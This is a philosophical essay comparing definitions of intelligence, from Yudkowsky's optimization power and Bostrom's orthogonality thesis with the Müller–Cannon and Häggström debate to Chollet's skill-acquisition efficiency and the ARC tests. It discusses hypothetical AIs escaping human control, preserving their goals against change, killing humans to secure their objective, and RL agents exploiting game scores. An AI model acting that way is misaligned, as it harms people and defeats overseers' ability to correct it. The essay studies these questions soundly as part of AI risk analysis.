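Yudkowsky answers that a claim about preferences must improve predictions. Someone playing Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves, so it helps to think of the machine as trying to win. The supposed preference for one sequence of coin tosses takes as long to describe as the sequence itself and doesn't help predict the next 30 tosses. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as well.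 Preferences usually stay stable for longer than it takes to observe them, so an observer can use them to predict later behavior.

*Measuring Optimization Power* acknowledges that this test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains, without thinking about what they want. The test also fails if an agent's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), because there is then no ranking from which to calculate a score.

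### Dividing by what?

One commenter objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs becomes much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still get the world to do his bidding, he must be very intelligent. Another commenter asked about a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him cleverer. Yudkowsky gave no rule for separating a person's intelligence from information they happened to acquire. The password could perhaps be counted as a resource, like the money, but so could much of the information that any intelligent person uses to solve problems.

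Hanson said that simply dividing a mind's output by its total resources made little sense. Economists describe a firm by its production function, which relates the amount it produces to the amounts of labour, machinery and other inputs it uses. Hanson thought one should study a mind in the same way, by asking how its output changes as each input changes.

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* concedes much of this. Yudkowsky calls the division "very naive" and "handwaving", and gives a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but 80-bit outcomes are about a trillion times rarer than 40-bit ones, so the second mind is probably better designed.

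Even a single method can get very different scores depending on how long it runs. A program that tries solutions at random and keeps the best typically reaches about 10 bits after 1,000 tries and 20 bits after 1,000,000, so its score falls from 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002.

Yudkowsky did not accept production functions as the remedy. Economists compare unlike inputs and outputs by their market prices, but those prices depend on someone in the market knowing what things are worth, and working that out is part of what an intelligent system does. Information is also hard to count, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. By that rule, the system that achieved 10 bits with 10 units still ranks above the one that needed 1,000, but the rule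 doesn't support calling it a hundred times as intelligent. The minds with 40 and 80 bits can't be ranked until someone tests them with equal resources.

Yudkowsky also gave up on exact measurement, because nobody can list and rank all the outcomes of a real-world problem. He regarded optimization power as an ideal that practical tests could approximate.

### From a blog to a working definition

The definition soon spread to MIRI's introductory texts, largely through Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute. In 2012 he and Anna Salamon used it in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in an academic book. Muehlhauser had posted the chapter online for comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. The chapter defines intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, so it can discuss machines without using humans as the standard.

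In the 2013 MIRI post *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser repeats the definition and derives it from Legg and Hutter's, which he calls the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. He imagines two agents that are equally able to shape the world to their preferences, but one needs far more resources. The agent that needs fewer seems to be optimizing more intelligently, so he divides optimization power by the resources used.

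The derivation makes the two definitions look more similar than they are, because it ignores the difference between rewards and preferences, and because Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out. In a footnote, the MIRI post suggests a more precise combination, which would average an agent's optimization power over a standard set of preferences and a standard set of environments, with a penalty for resource use. The sets would favour things people care about, such as doing science or achieving goals in our solar system, over painting abstract art or achieving goals inside a black hole. Unlike universal intelligence, this measure would give the real world substantial weight, but someone would have to choose the sets.

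Readers of the 2012 draft noticed that the definition did not always suit the chapter's argument. One pointed out that if all resources count, bacteria might be smarter than humans, since they accomplish far less but also use far less. The same reader proposed separating internal resources, such as a larger brain, from external ones, such as a larger bank account. The comparison would then be between agents with the same available actions, regardless of brain size. This fits the ordinary use of "intelligence" well, but it no longer accounts for how much computation an agent uses.

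The draft also said that extra computing power might make AIs vastly more intelligent. Several readers objected that, by the chapter's own definition, more hardware increases a machine's optimization power but not its intelligence, and one suggested changing the wording. The correction does little to weaken the risk argument. In his September post, Yudkowsky had written that the idea of a powerful optimization process is enough to discuss whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine wipes out humanity, he argued, it makes no difference that someone had called it mechanical and "not really intelligent". It also wouldn't matter that the machine had needed a thousand times more hardware than a better design.

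## Did Bostrom use one meaning of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon argue that Bostrom's case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in one sense to show that people would lose control of AI, and in another to show that the AI could have any goal. They think this inconsistency is fatal to his argument. A change of wording would have fixed the similar one in Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft.

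### Two wordings

In 2012, Bostrom defined intelligence as instrumental reasoning, or "instrumental rationality". This definition supports the orthogonality thesis because an agent that is good at working out how to achieve an end can use that ability for any end, so its intelligence does not determine its ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary, notes that the matching chapter of his 2014 book makes almost the same case.

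The book's broader definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", supports the claim that people could lose control. People could easily contain a machine that outdid them only at chess, but perhaps not one that also outdid them at science, strategy and persuasion.

Bostrom chose the narrow meaning deliberately. He avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers use it for more than finding means to an end. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and argued that it is irrational for him to prefer great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly and would then be very intelligent. By the same definition, a machine could be very intelligent without grasping moral truths, even if those truths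 would motivate anyone who fully understood them.

The 2012 paper also uses this meaning for superintelligence, which it describes as an agent whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. The paper is internally consistent, but combining its orthogonality thesis with the book's definition creates a problem, because "virtually all domains of interest" seems to include ethics.

### The charge of invalidity

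Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument, but they read "intelligence" differently in each. They think the first premise, which they call the "singularity claim", is true if it is about general intelligence, meaning the kind people have but at a higher level. They think the second, the orthogonality thesis, is true if it is about instrumental intelligence, their term for the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on that goal. This corresponds to Bostrom's instrumental rationality.

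An argument with true premises can still fail if a word changes meaning between them. For example, banks lend money and the Thames has banks, but it doesn't follow that the Thames has something that lends money. One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might still affect its goals.

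The argument would be valid if "intelligence" had the same meaning throughout, but they think either meaning makes one premise doubtful:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would a superintelligent AI escape control? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, because it could reflect on its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because it could not see beyond its task | Yes |

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who signs as VCM, evidently Müller, restated the argument more formally. He argued that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, humanity faces an existential risk. This version is valid, and the dispute is then over whether a single system could meet both conditions. He also conceded that he and Cannon had meant "definitely" out of control, and that the argument perhaps doesn't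 require this. It doesn't, because a serious chance of losing control is enough to create a risk.

### Would a general intelligence revise its goals?

People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and change them. Müller and Cannon argue that even someone who grew up with the goal of counting sand grains or making paperclips could think it over and give it up. A machine that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality could reply that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never change them as a result, or would change them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four replies because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

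In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) agrees with them about two of these replies. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since people can. It would also act on any new goals, because he defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to change them rarely or never, because it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each choice would lead to. It would usually keep its present goal.

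Bostrom had called an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity" and listed some exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it enough to make deals. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer threatened by a more powerful AI, which will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer makes ecosystem preservation its goal. If the maximizer agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer accepts because changing its goal leads to more paperclips than refusing.

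Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), describe other cases in which an AI changes its own goal. They say these cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, in which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment. The cases don't refute a weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. They also give no reason to expect the AI to become more ethical, because its new goal depends on who threatens it or makes it an offer.

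Häggström suggests that people try out different goals because they lack a clear view of what they want. If so, their flexibility is not a sign of greater intelligence. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine switched for that reason, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips.

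This answer is weak because it can explain away any change of goals, in people as well as machines. The critics' position has a similar gap, since VCM admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of goals. He wondered whether some goal would have to stay fixed for anyone to judge anything, which is close to Häggström's own view.

Häggström's argument also covers only the changes that a machine chooses. A lawyer who studies a client's life to win a case may end up caring about the client without having chosen to. A machine's goal might change in a similar way, but the new goal could be anything. This possibility therefore makes a stable goal less certain without making a good one more likely.

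### Can a chess program see beyond the board?

If both premises are about instrumental rationality, the orthogonality thesis holds but the singularity claim is in doubt. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superhumanly good at finding means to an end. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, were already that good at board games, and they posed no existential risk. A chess program optimizes its play on 64 squares and has no information about the rest of the world, or even about its own workings or what the pieces look like.

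Omohundro's chess computer, by contrast, realizes that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal. To think of this, it has to step outside what Müller and Cannon call its frame, the range of things it considers relevant. They take the term from the frame problem in AI, the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation.

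Müller and Cannon consider the ability to move between frames an important feature of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child may lose on purpose so that both enjoy the game. A foot soldier has to find good ways to follow orders and stay alive, but a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to see that its power supply matters would stop before seeing that it should reflect on its goals. Müller thinks an AI needs a fairly high degree of generality to be an existential risk, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

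The examples do not support this last step. The general gives up a battle to help win the war, and the adult loses the game because winning was not the purpose. Both drop an instrumental goal for another goal they already had. They consider more facts and more possible actions than the soldier or the chess program, but they are still looking for means to an end. The general does not ask the separate question of whether the war is worth winning. Müller and Cannon also mention a player who feels ethically obliged to stop mid-game to attend to something more important, but even this player may have cared about other things more than chess all along.

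Häggström goes further and treats all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample, because he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. This settles less than he suggests, because the phrase "instrumental reasoning" does not specify how much of it a system has. The chess program and the general are both good at finding means, but only the general can find them in unfamiliar surroundings. Müller and Cannon are right that great skill within a frame does not bring the ability to widen it, and that the risk argument depends on this ability.

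VCM acknowledged that the paper had left instrumental intelligence somewhat under-defined too, as something like "if I had that utility function, what would I do?" He doubted that this "me in the machine" picture describes what a real machine would do, and said that people who rely on it should give a more detailed account. This demand is fair, because a person who imagines being a chess computer draws on a human understanding of electricity and off switches, which the computer would have to acquire somehow.

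### What a Go program could think

Müller and Cannon also imagine a massively improved AlphaGo, "AlphaGo+++", which maximizes expected utility and wants to win at Go. They list four thoughts that are supposedly accessible to it:

- It can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if it is off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
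- It should kill all humans, because that would make it more likely to win.

Ten other thoughts are supposedly inaccessible to the program. Three are about its own conduct: that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, and that some things are more important than Go. Four are about people: that stabbing someone hurts them, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, that world domination may cause suffering and violate rights, and that killing everyone has negative utility. Three are general: that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, that some goals are better than others, and that the most overall utility is better than the least. Müller and Cannon think the line between the accessible and inaccessible thoughts is arbitrary.

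Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program can consider anything a human can, so all the thoughts are at least weakly accessible to it. Whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, since greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

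Whether the ethical thoughts are true depends on what "utility" means. If it means the number of Go games the program wins, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as that number stays the same. If it means the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well calculate that killing everyone would reduce it. But the program would have no reason to refrain, because its goal is to win at Go, not to preserve that balance.

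VCM explained that "overall utility" in the list did mean pleasure and pain, in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian sense. He added that, on his and Cannon's interpretation, the orthogonality thesis rules out even considering whether a world with more pleasure is better. This is mistaken because the thesis doesn't limit what an agent can consider or believe. Dung (2024) points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis is compatible with a machine that gives the world's best answers to ethical questions and writes excellent ethics papers, but has no interest in doing what it says is right.

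Müller and Cannon had considered a similar defense, in which the machine has moral insight but no moral motivation. They asked whether such insight is possible, whether a superintelligence could exist without motivation, and whether it would then be dangerous. They also thought this defense would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But the imaginary Go program is motivated only to win at Go, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand ethics and still want only that. The remaining question is whether anyone can fully understand that an action is wrong and not be moved at all.

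### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström doubts this, but he asks what it would take for such truths to turn a paperclip maximizer away from paperclips. The truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that if it holds, most of his argument about goal change fails. His answer to Lindenfors also fails in that case, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

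Professional philosophers are divided about both parts of this combination. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and about 45% rejected or leaned against it. These figures don't show how many hold both views, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

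Even if internalism is true, an agent may not act on its moral judgments. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgment and "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it, and a stronger desire can outweigh a minimal motivation. Bostrom had already relied on this possibility when he wrote that an agent could pursue any course of action if it had sufficiently strong standing desires. According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a staunch realist would answer that moral beliefs would override everything else.

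Dung illustrates a more basic objection with the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who can say exactly what is right but feels no inclination to do it. Internalists usually accept that such people exist and deny only that their statements are genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but withholding the term "moral judgment" would not stop the machine. The objection works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. It does not refute the view that enough intelligence brings full moral understanding and that this understanding changes what an agent wants. That is a claim about minds, and its defenders would need an argument that moral understanding comes with the skills a machine would use to escape control. Bostrom's 2014 definition does not provide one, since a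 machine can exceed humans in "virtually all" domains and still fall short in moral understanding.

The Tall Order would not guarantee human survival either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement for that. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, though they don't advocate it and doubt that "risk" would then be the right word. *Against Coercion* (2026), which is hopeful about AI discovering objective values, also accepts that such an AI would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

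AIs might also be limited to certain goals without all being led to the same one. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of following an AI's goal as it changes over time and asking where it could settle. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal, and according to the Tall Order, only on the true morality. If there were a limited number of stable goals, designers would have some choice among them. VCM said that he and Cannon assume the results of reflection would be "not random", but even then every stable goal could be harmful.

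Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero. This is right, but the remaining risk could still be tiny. His estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within 100 years rests on a separate, book-length argument.

### A wide view and a fixed goal

The risk argument therefore needs a machine that can handle unfamiliar situations and recognize what in the wider world is relevant to its goal, without revising that goal. Such a machine combines a stable final goal with wide generalization, which is a matter of degree that Chollet tries to make precise. If "intelligence" means wide generalization in both premises, the argument uses the word consistently. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses the word in a similar way, defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range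 of goals in a broad range of environments, which does not require changing those goals. On this reading, the orthogonality thesis has to hold for systems that generalize widely, which is a stronger claim than that it holds for chess programs.

Müller and Cannon's objection does not show that the combination is impossible. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers every computable environment, so it is not confined to any frame, and it could predict exactly what a moral philosopher would write if that helped it to collect reward. It would still choose its actions by reward alone. Müller and Cannon note that systems like AIXI have no way to revise their reward functions, and they leave open whether designers could find a technical "middle way" between instrumental and general intelligence. But nobody can build AIXI, so it shows only that the combination is coherent. Systems that people can build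 have to learn, and learning might tie abilities to goals in ways that the definitions do not show.

Dung discusses a suggestion of this kind by the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws partly on evidence about psychopaths to propose that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other. Machines with broad problem-solving ability would then usually acquire moral abilities too. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, but it could make a catastrophe much less likely. Dung replies that moral abilities are different from moral motives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and values more broadly, and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they treat the two as absolutely independent. But even if evolution linked them in animals, a machine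 with a different history might not have that link.

Moral understanding could also matter earlier, when a system is acquiring its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models have a high degree of moral understanding, and argues that this makes them much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. Häggström's argument does not address this, because it is about why a machine would keep a goal it already has. If a system gets its goals from human instructions, understanding what people meant could make it more likely to acquire the intended goal.

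Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Neither the appeal to ethical reflection nor the appeal to internalism is an argument for this. Current reinforcement learning is some evidence against such a requirement, since developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify. Programs trained on video games often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles, and keep using them indefinitely, however pointless they are. But a game score is a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, a system with that ability would have fewer possible goals than Bostrom supposed, and some of those might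 still be dangerous.

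## What does Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency measure?

The risk argument depends on a machine that can cope with situations nobody prepared it for, and Chollet's definition is an attempt to measure that ability. He objected that developers can produce skill at a particular task just by supplying enough data. His extreme example is a lookup table. With enough recorded play from any one game, it could master that game by finding a position very like the current one and copying the move that worked there, but it would be useless in any other game.

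His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) points out that a human professional spends fewer than ten years learning the same game. Within days of OpenAI Five's public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

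Testing a system on many tasks instead of one doesn't help if its developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for all of them. Human intelligence tests have the same weakness when machines take them. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. In Chollet's view, Evans took the test himself, because he had worked out the solution in the abstract and put it into code.

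### Degrees of generalization

Chollet uses "generalization" for the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New instances of a familiar task, after many examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photos it has not seen |
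| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

In 2019 Chollet placed machine learning at the level of local generalization and thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. He reserves the word "intelligence" for extreme generalization.

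A situation can be new to a system without being new to its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photos and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. Even those thousand photos are new to the program, but classifying them correctly shows only that the engineer did the work properly. Chollet therefore defines developer-aware generalization, which counts only situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. In effect, it treats the developer as part of the system. For people, evolution takes the developer's place, and they generalize in this stricter sense too. For example, they can learn to drive cars, although humans did not evolve to do so.

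### A task, a system and a skill program

Chollet's formal definition separates the thing that has a skill from the thing that acquires it. A task presents situations, and a scoring function rates each response. The intelligent system writes a skill program that responds to the situations. During training, the task returns feedback on the responses, and the intelligent system may use it to write a better program. During evaluation, the last program faces new situations and the intelligent system can no longer change it. The program's average score in evaluation is its skill.

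In the coin game, an intelligent system might start with a program that always guesses "one". After seeing two heads come up repeatedly, it switches to a program that always guesses "two". During evaluation, this program earns the same as it would if an engineer who knew the coins were biased had written it. The evaluation can't show whether the intelligent system worked anything out, so Chollet has to look at what it started with and what happened in training.

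### The formula

Chollet measures both in bits, using the same Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. H(*s*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *s*, and H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* given *t* as input. If *t* already contains most of *s*, H(*s* | *t*) is small.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches a required level of skill in evaluation. Three quantities describe how the system got there, each as a fraction of the length of Sol:

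- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) ÷ H(Sol). TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and IS₀ is the intelligent system as it was before training. GD is the share of the solution that is missing from both.
- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] ÷ H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- Experience: E = the sum over all training steps of [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] ÷ H(Sol). ISₜ is the system at step *t*, and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. E adds up the information that was both relevant to the solution and new to the system.

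The intelligence of the system is then

I = average, over every task in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E).

- The scope is the set of tasks over which someone wants to measure intelligence.
- θ is the required level of skill at the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.

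Before weighting, each task's contribution to the score is its generalization difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. A system scores highly if it had little relevant information and still handled situations that its training did little to prepare it for.

Experience in this sense, E, counts only relevant information that the system has not already absorbed, so it differs from the amount of training. A million irrelevant pictures add nothing to E. Repeated data adds to E only if the system failed to absorb it before. Two programs could therefore play the same number of games and end up with very different values of E.

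### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the training situations are enough to work out half of it, so the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Two systems reach the required skill. To keep the arithmetic simple, θ and ω are both 1 and each system has a single course of training.

| System | Bits at the start | Bits from experience | P + E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
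| A | 10 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 |

Their skill is equal, but A is more than twice as intelligent, because B began with most of the answer.

The table gives both systems the same generalization difficulty, ignoring what each knew beforehand. The formula uses a developer-aware version that accounts for this prior knowledge. B lacked only 40 bits at the start, so its generalization difficulty is at most 0.4 and its score at most 0.44. A's generalization difficulty is between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on how much the 10 bits it started with overlap with what the training situations reveal, and its score is between 1 and 1.25. A program that started with the entire solution would score zero, however well it performed.

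A could succeed with only 40 of the 100 bits because the formula does not require its program to be the shortest one. A may have reached the required skill with a longer program that has little in common with Sol. If A had found Sol itself, all 100 bits would have had to come from its initial state or its data (lucky guesses aside), because calculation alone cannot create information of this kind. So among systems that find the shortest solution, P + E never falls below 1, and they can differ only in generalization difficulty and in how much information they had to receive more than once. Dividing by priors plus experience therefore does less to distinguish these systems than the example suggests.

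### Costs, goals and the human level

Chollet's formula counts only information. He notes that one could also consider how efficiently a system uses computation, time and energy, and how much risk it runs while gaining experience, but he leaves these out. Legg and Hutter ignored computation too, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to divide by it. Because of this omission, the measure could overstate or understate how dangerous a particular machine is. A very data-efficient learner could be too slow to be dangerous, while one that needs far more data can compensate with hardware, as OpenAI Five did by playing 45,000 years' worth of games in far less than a human lifetime.

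The formalism also assumes that the intelligent system tries to write programs that score well, without explaining why it would. The task supplies the goal, much as the environment does in Legg and Hutter's framework, and the score does not measure what a system would pursue if nobody set it a task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), likewise finds that this definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

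Chollet wants to compare machines with humans, but he says that human efficiency need not be an upper bound. His formula allows for a system that needs a tenth of the experience a person needs.

### His case against universal intelligence

Chollet quotes Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments as a fair summary of the field, but objects that it conflates skill ("achieving goals") with adaptation ("a wide range of environments"). He grants that an agent would have to learn if it did not know the environments in advance, but the sentence leaves this implicit.

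The objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, although that formula rewards fast learning. In the example with two environments, the program hard-coded for both scored higher than either learner, but it would score zero under Chollet's formula. Legg and Hutter would not regard their result as a mistake, because they were measuring what an agent achieves. The objection is therefore only that what an agent achieves is a poor guide for researchers who want machines that adapt.

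Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Any intelligence, including the human kind, is therefore suited to some range of problems. For example, people have strong intuitions about two and three dimensions but almost none about four. They are good at seeing a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, though the two problems are nearly the same for a computer.

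Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person will do better than an unfit one at most sports, including unfamiliar ones, so fitness is a real and fairly general property. But if fitness were defined as average performance at a random place in the solar system, no human would have any. He thinks a measure of intelligence should likewise state its scope, and he chooses the range of tasks within human experience.

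The theorems alone do not refute universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter do not weight all environments equally. But their weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which supports Chollet's conclusion that intelligence is relative, even though their work belongs to the tradition he criticizes. Unlike them, he states openly what he measures intelligence relative to.

### Can anyone calculate it?

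Like Legg and Hutter's measure, all three of Chollet's quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) adds that no program can even approximate it to within a fixed number of bits. Gurevich, a logician, likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the formal version unconvincing, and observes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

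Gurevich also shows that the numbers depend on the programming language. The choice of language is usually treated as unimportant because it changes program lengths by at most a constant, but adding a constant to two lengths can greatly change their ratio. If the missing part of a solution is 1 bit long and the whole is 100 bits, the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where both are a million bits longer, the same task has a generalization difficulty of almost 1.

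This affects some comparisons more than others. Suppose every program in the worked example needs an extra 100 bits. The generalization difficulty rises from 0.5 to 0.75, A's score rises from 1.25 to 3.75, and B's rises from 0.56 to 1.67. Both scores triple, so A is still rated 2.25 times as intelligent as B. An average over many tasks is less stable, because the same 100 bits would inflate the scores on short solutions far more than those on long ones. A language with a special short command for one particular solution could distort the comparison even more.

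Gurevich accepts in principle that one can fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. He thinks the theory can serve as inspiration and that Chollet's approach does not really rest on it. This seems right, because the formula shows what a fair comparison has to control for even if nobody ever puts numbers into it.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula does not, because E is the total experience needed to reach the required skill. But an uneven rate does make the ranking depend on which skill level the evaluator requires. Suppose a quick starter needs 10 bits of experience to reach 60% of the maximum score and 80 bits to reach 90%, while a steady learner needs 30 and 50. If their priors are equal, the quick starter counts as more intelligent when the required score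 is 60%, and the steady learner when it is 90%.

### The priors of a pretrained model

The definition is much harder to apply to large language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a task. This makes it unclear where a model's priors end and its experience begins. The text counts as experience if measurement starts before training, but whatever the model has retained from it counts as priors if measurement starts when a user gives the model a puzzle. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, fits the second reading, since it describes prior knowledge as what an entity already has before it is introduced to a task. The choice affects the score because the developer-aware formula subtracts anything the system knew at the start from the generalization difficulty.

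On either reading, someone would have to find out how much of a solution is already in the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of this problem from tests of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the test's name nor any colours. Its reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code the test uses. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of material about the test. Chollet and colleagues believe that this knowledge helped models solve the puzzles, but they could not say by how much. If the test's designers cannot estimate this for their own puzzles, nobody is likely to do it for tasks in general.

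### A human-centred scope

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also objects that Chollet gains precision by being anthropocentric. Chollet deliberately uses human cognition as his frame of reference because he thinks a measure with no scope would be empty or arbitrary. As a result, his definition cannot rank minds whose strengths lie outside human experience, such as a machine that reasons easily in four dimensions. This limitation does little to weaken the risk argument, which is concerned with science, strategy and persuasion, all of which are within the human range.

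When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant raised the more basic question of what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. One candidate is the general factor of intelligence, which Chollet matches to extreme generalization. Psychologists infer this factor from the fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But it describes differences between people, who have similar priors. Whether it corresponds to anything in a machine with entirely different priors is an open question.

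### How the ARC tests approximate the definition

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test designed to try to hold the formula's terms fixed. He published it with the definition in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might move every shape until it touches a wall.

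To control for priors, the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four: that objects persist and can collide, some simple geometry, counting, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no language, because it would favour whoever had learned it. To control for experience, every test-taker sees the same few examples. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official puzzles are secret, so neither the system nor its developer can prepare for them. If these controls work, systems differ only in how well they use the same information, and an ordinary score measures efficiency.

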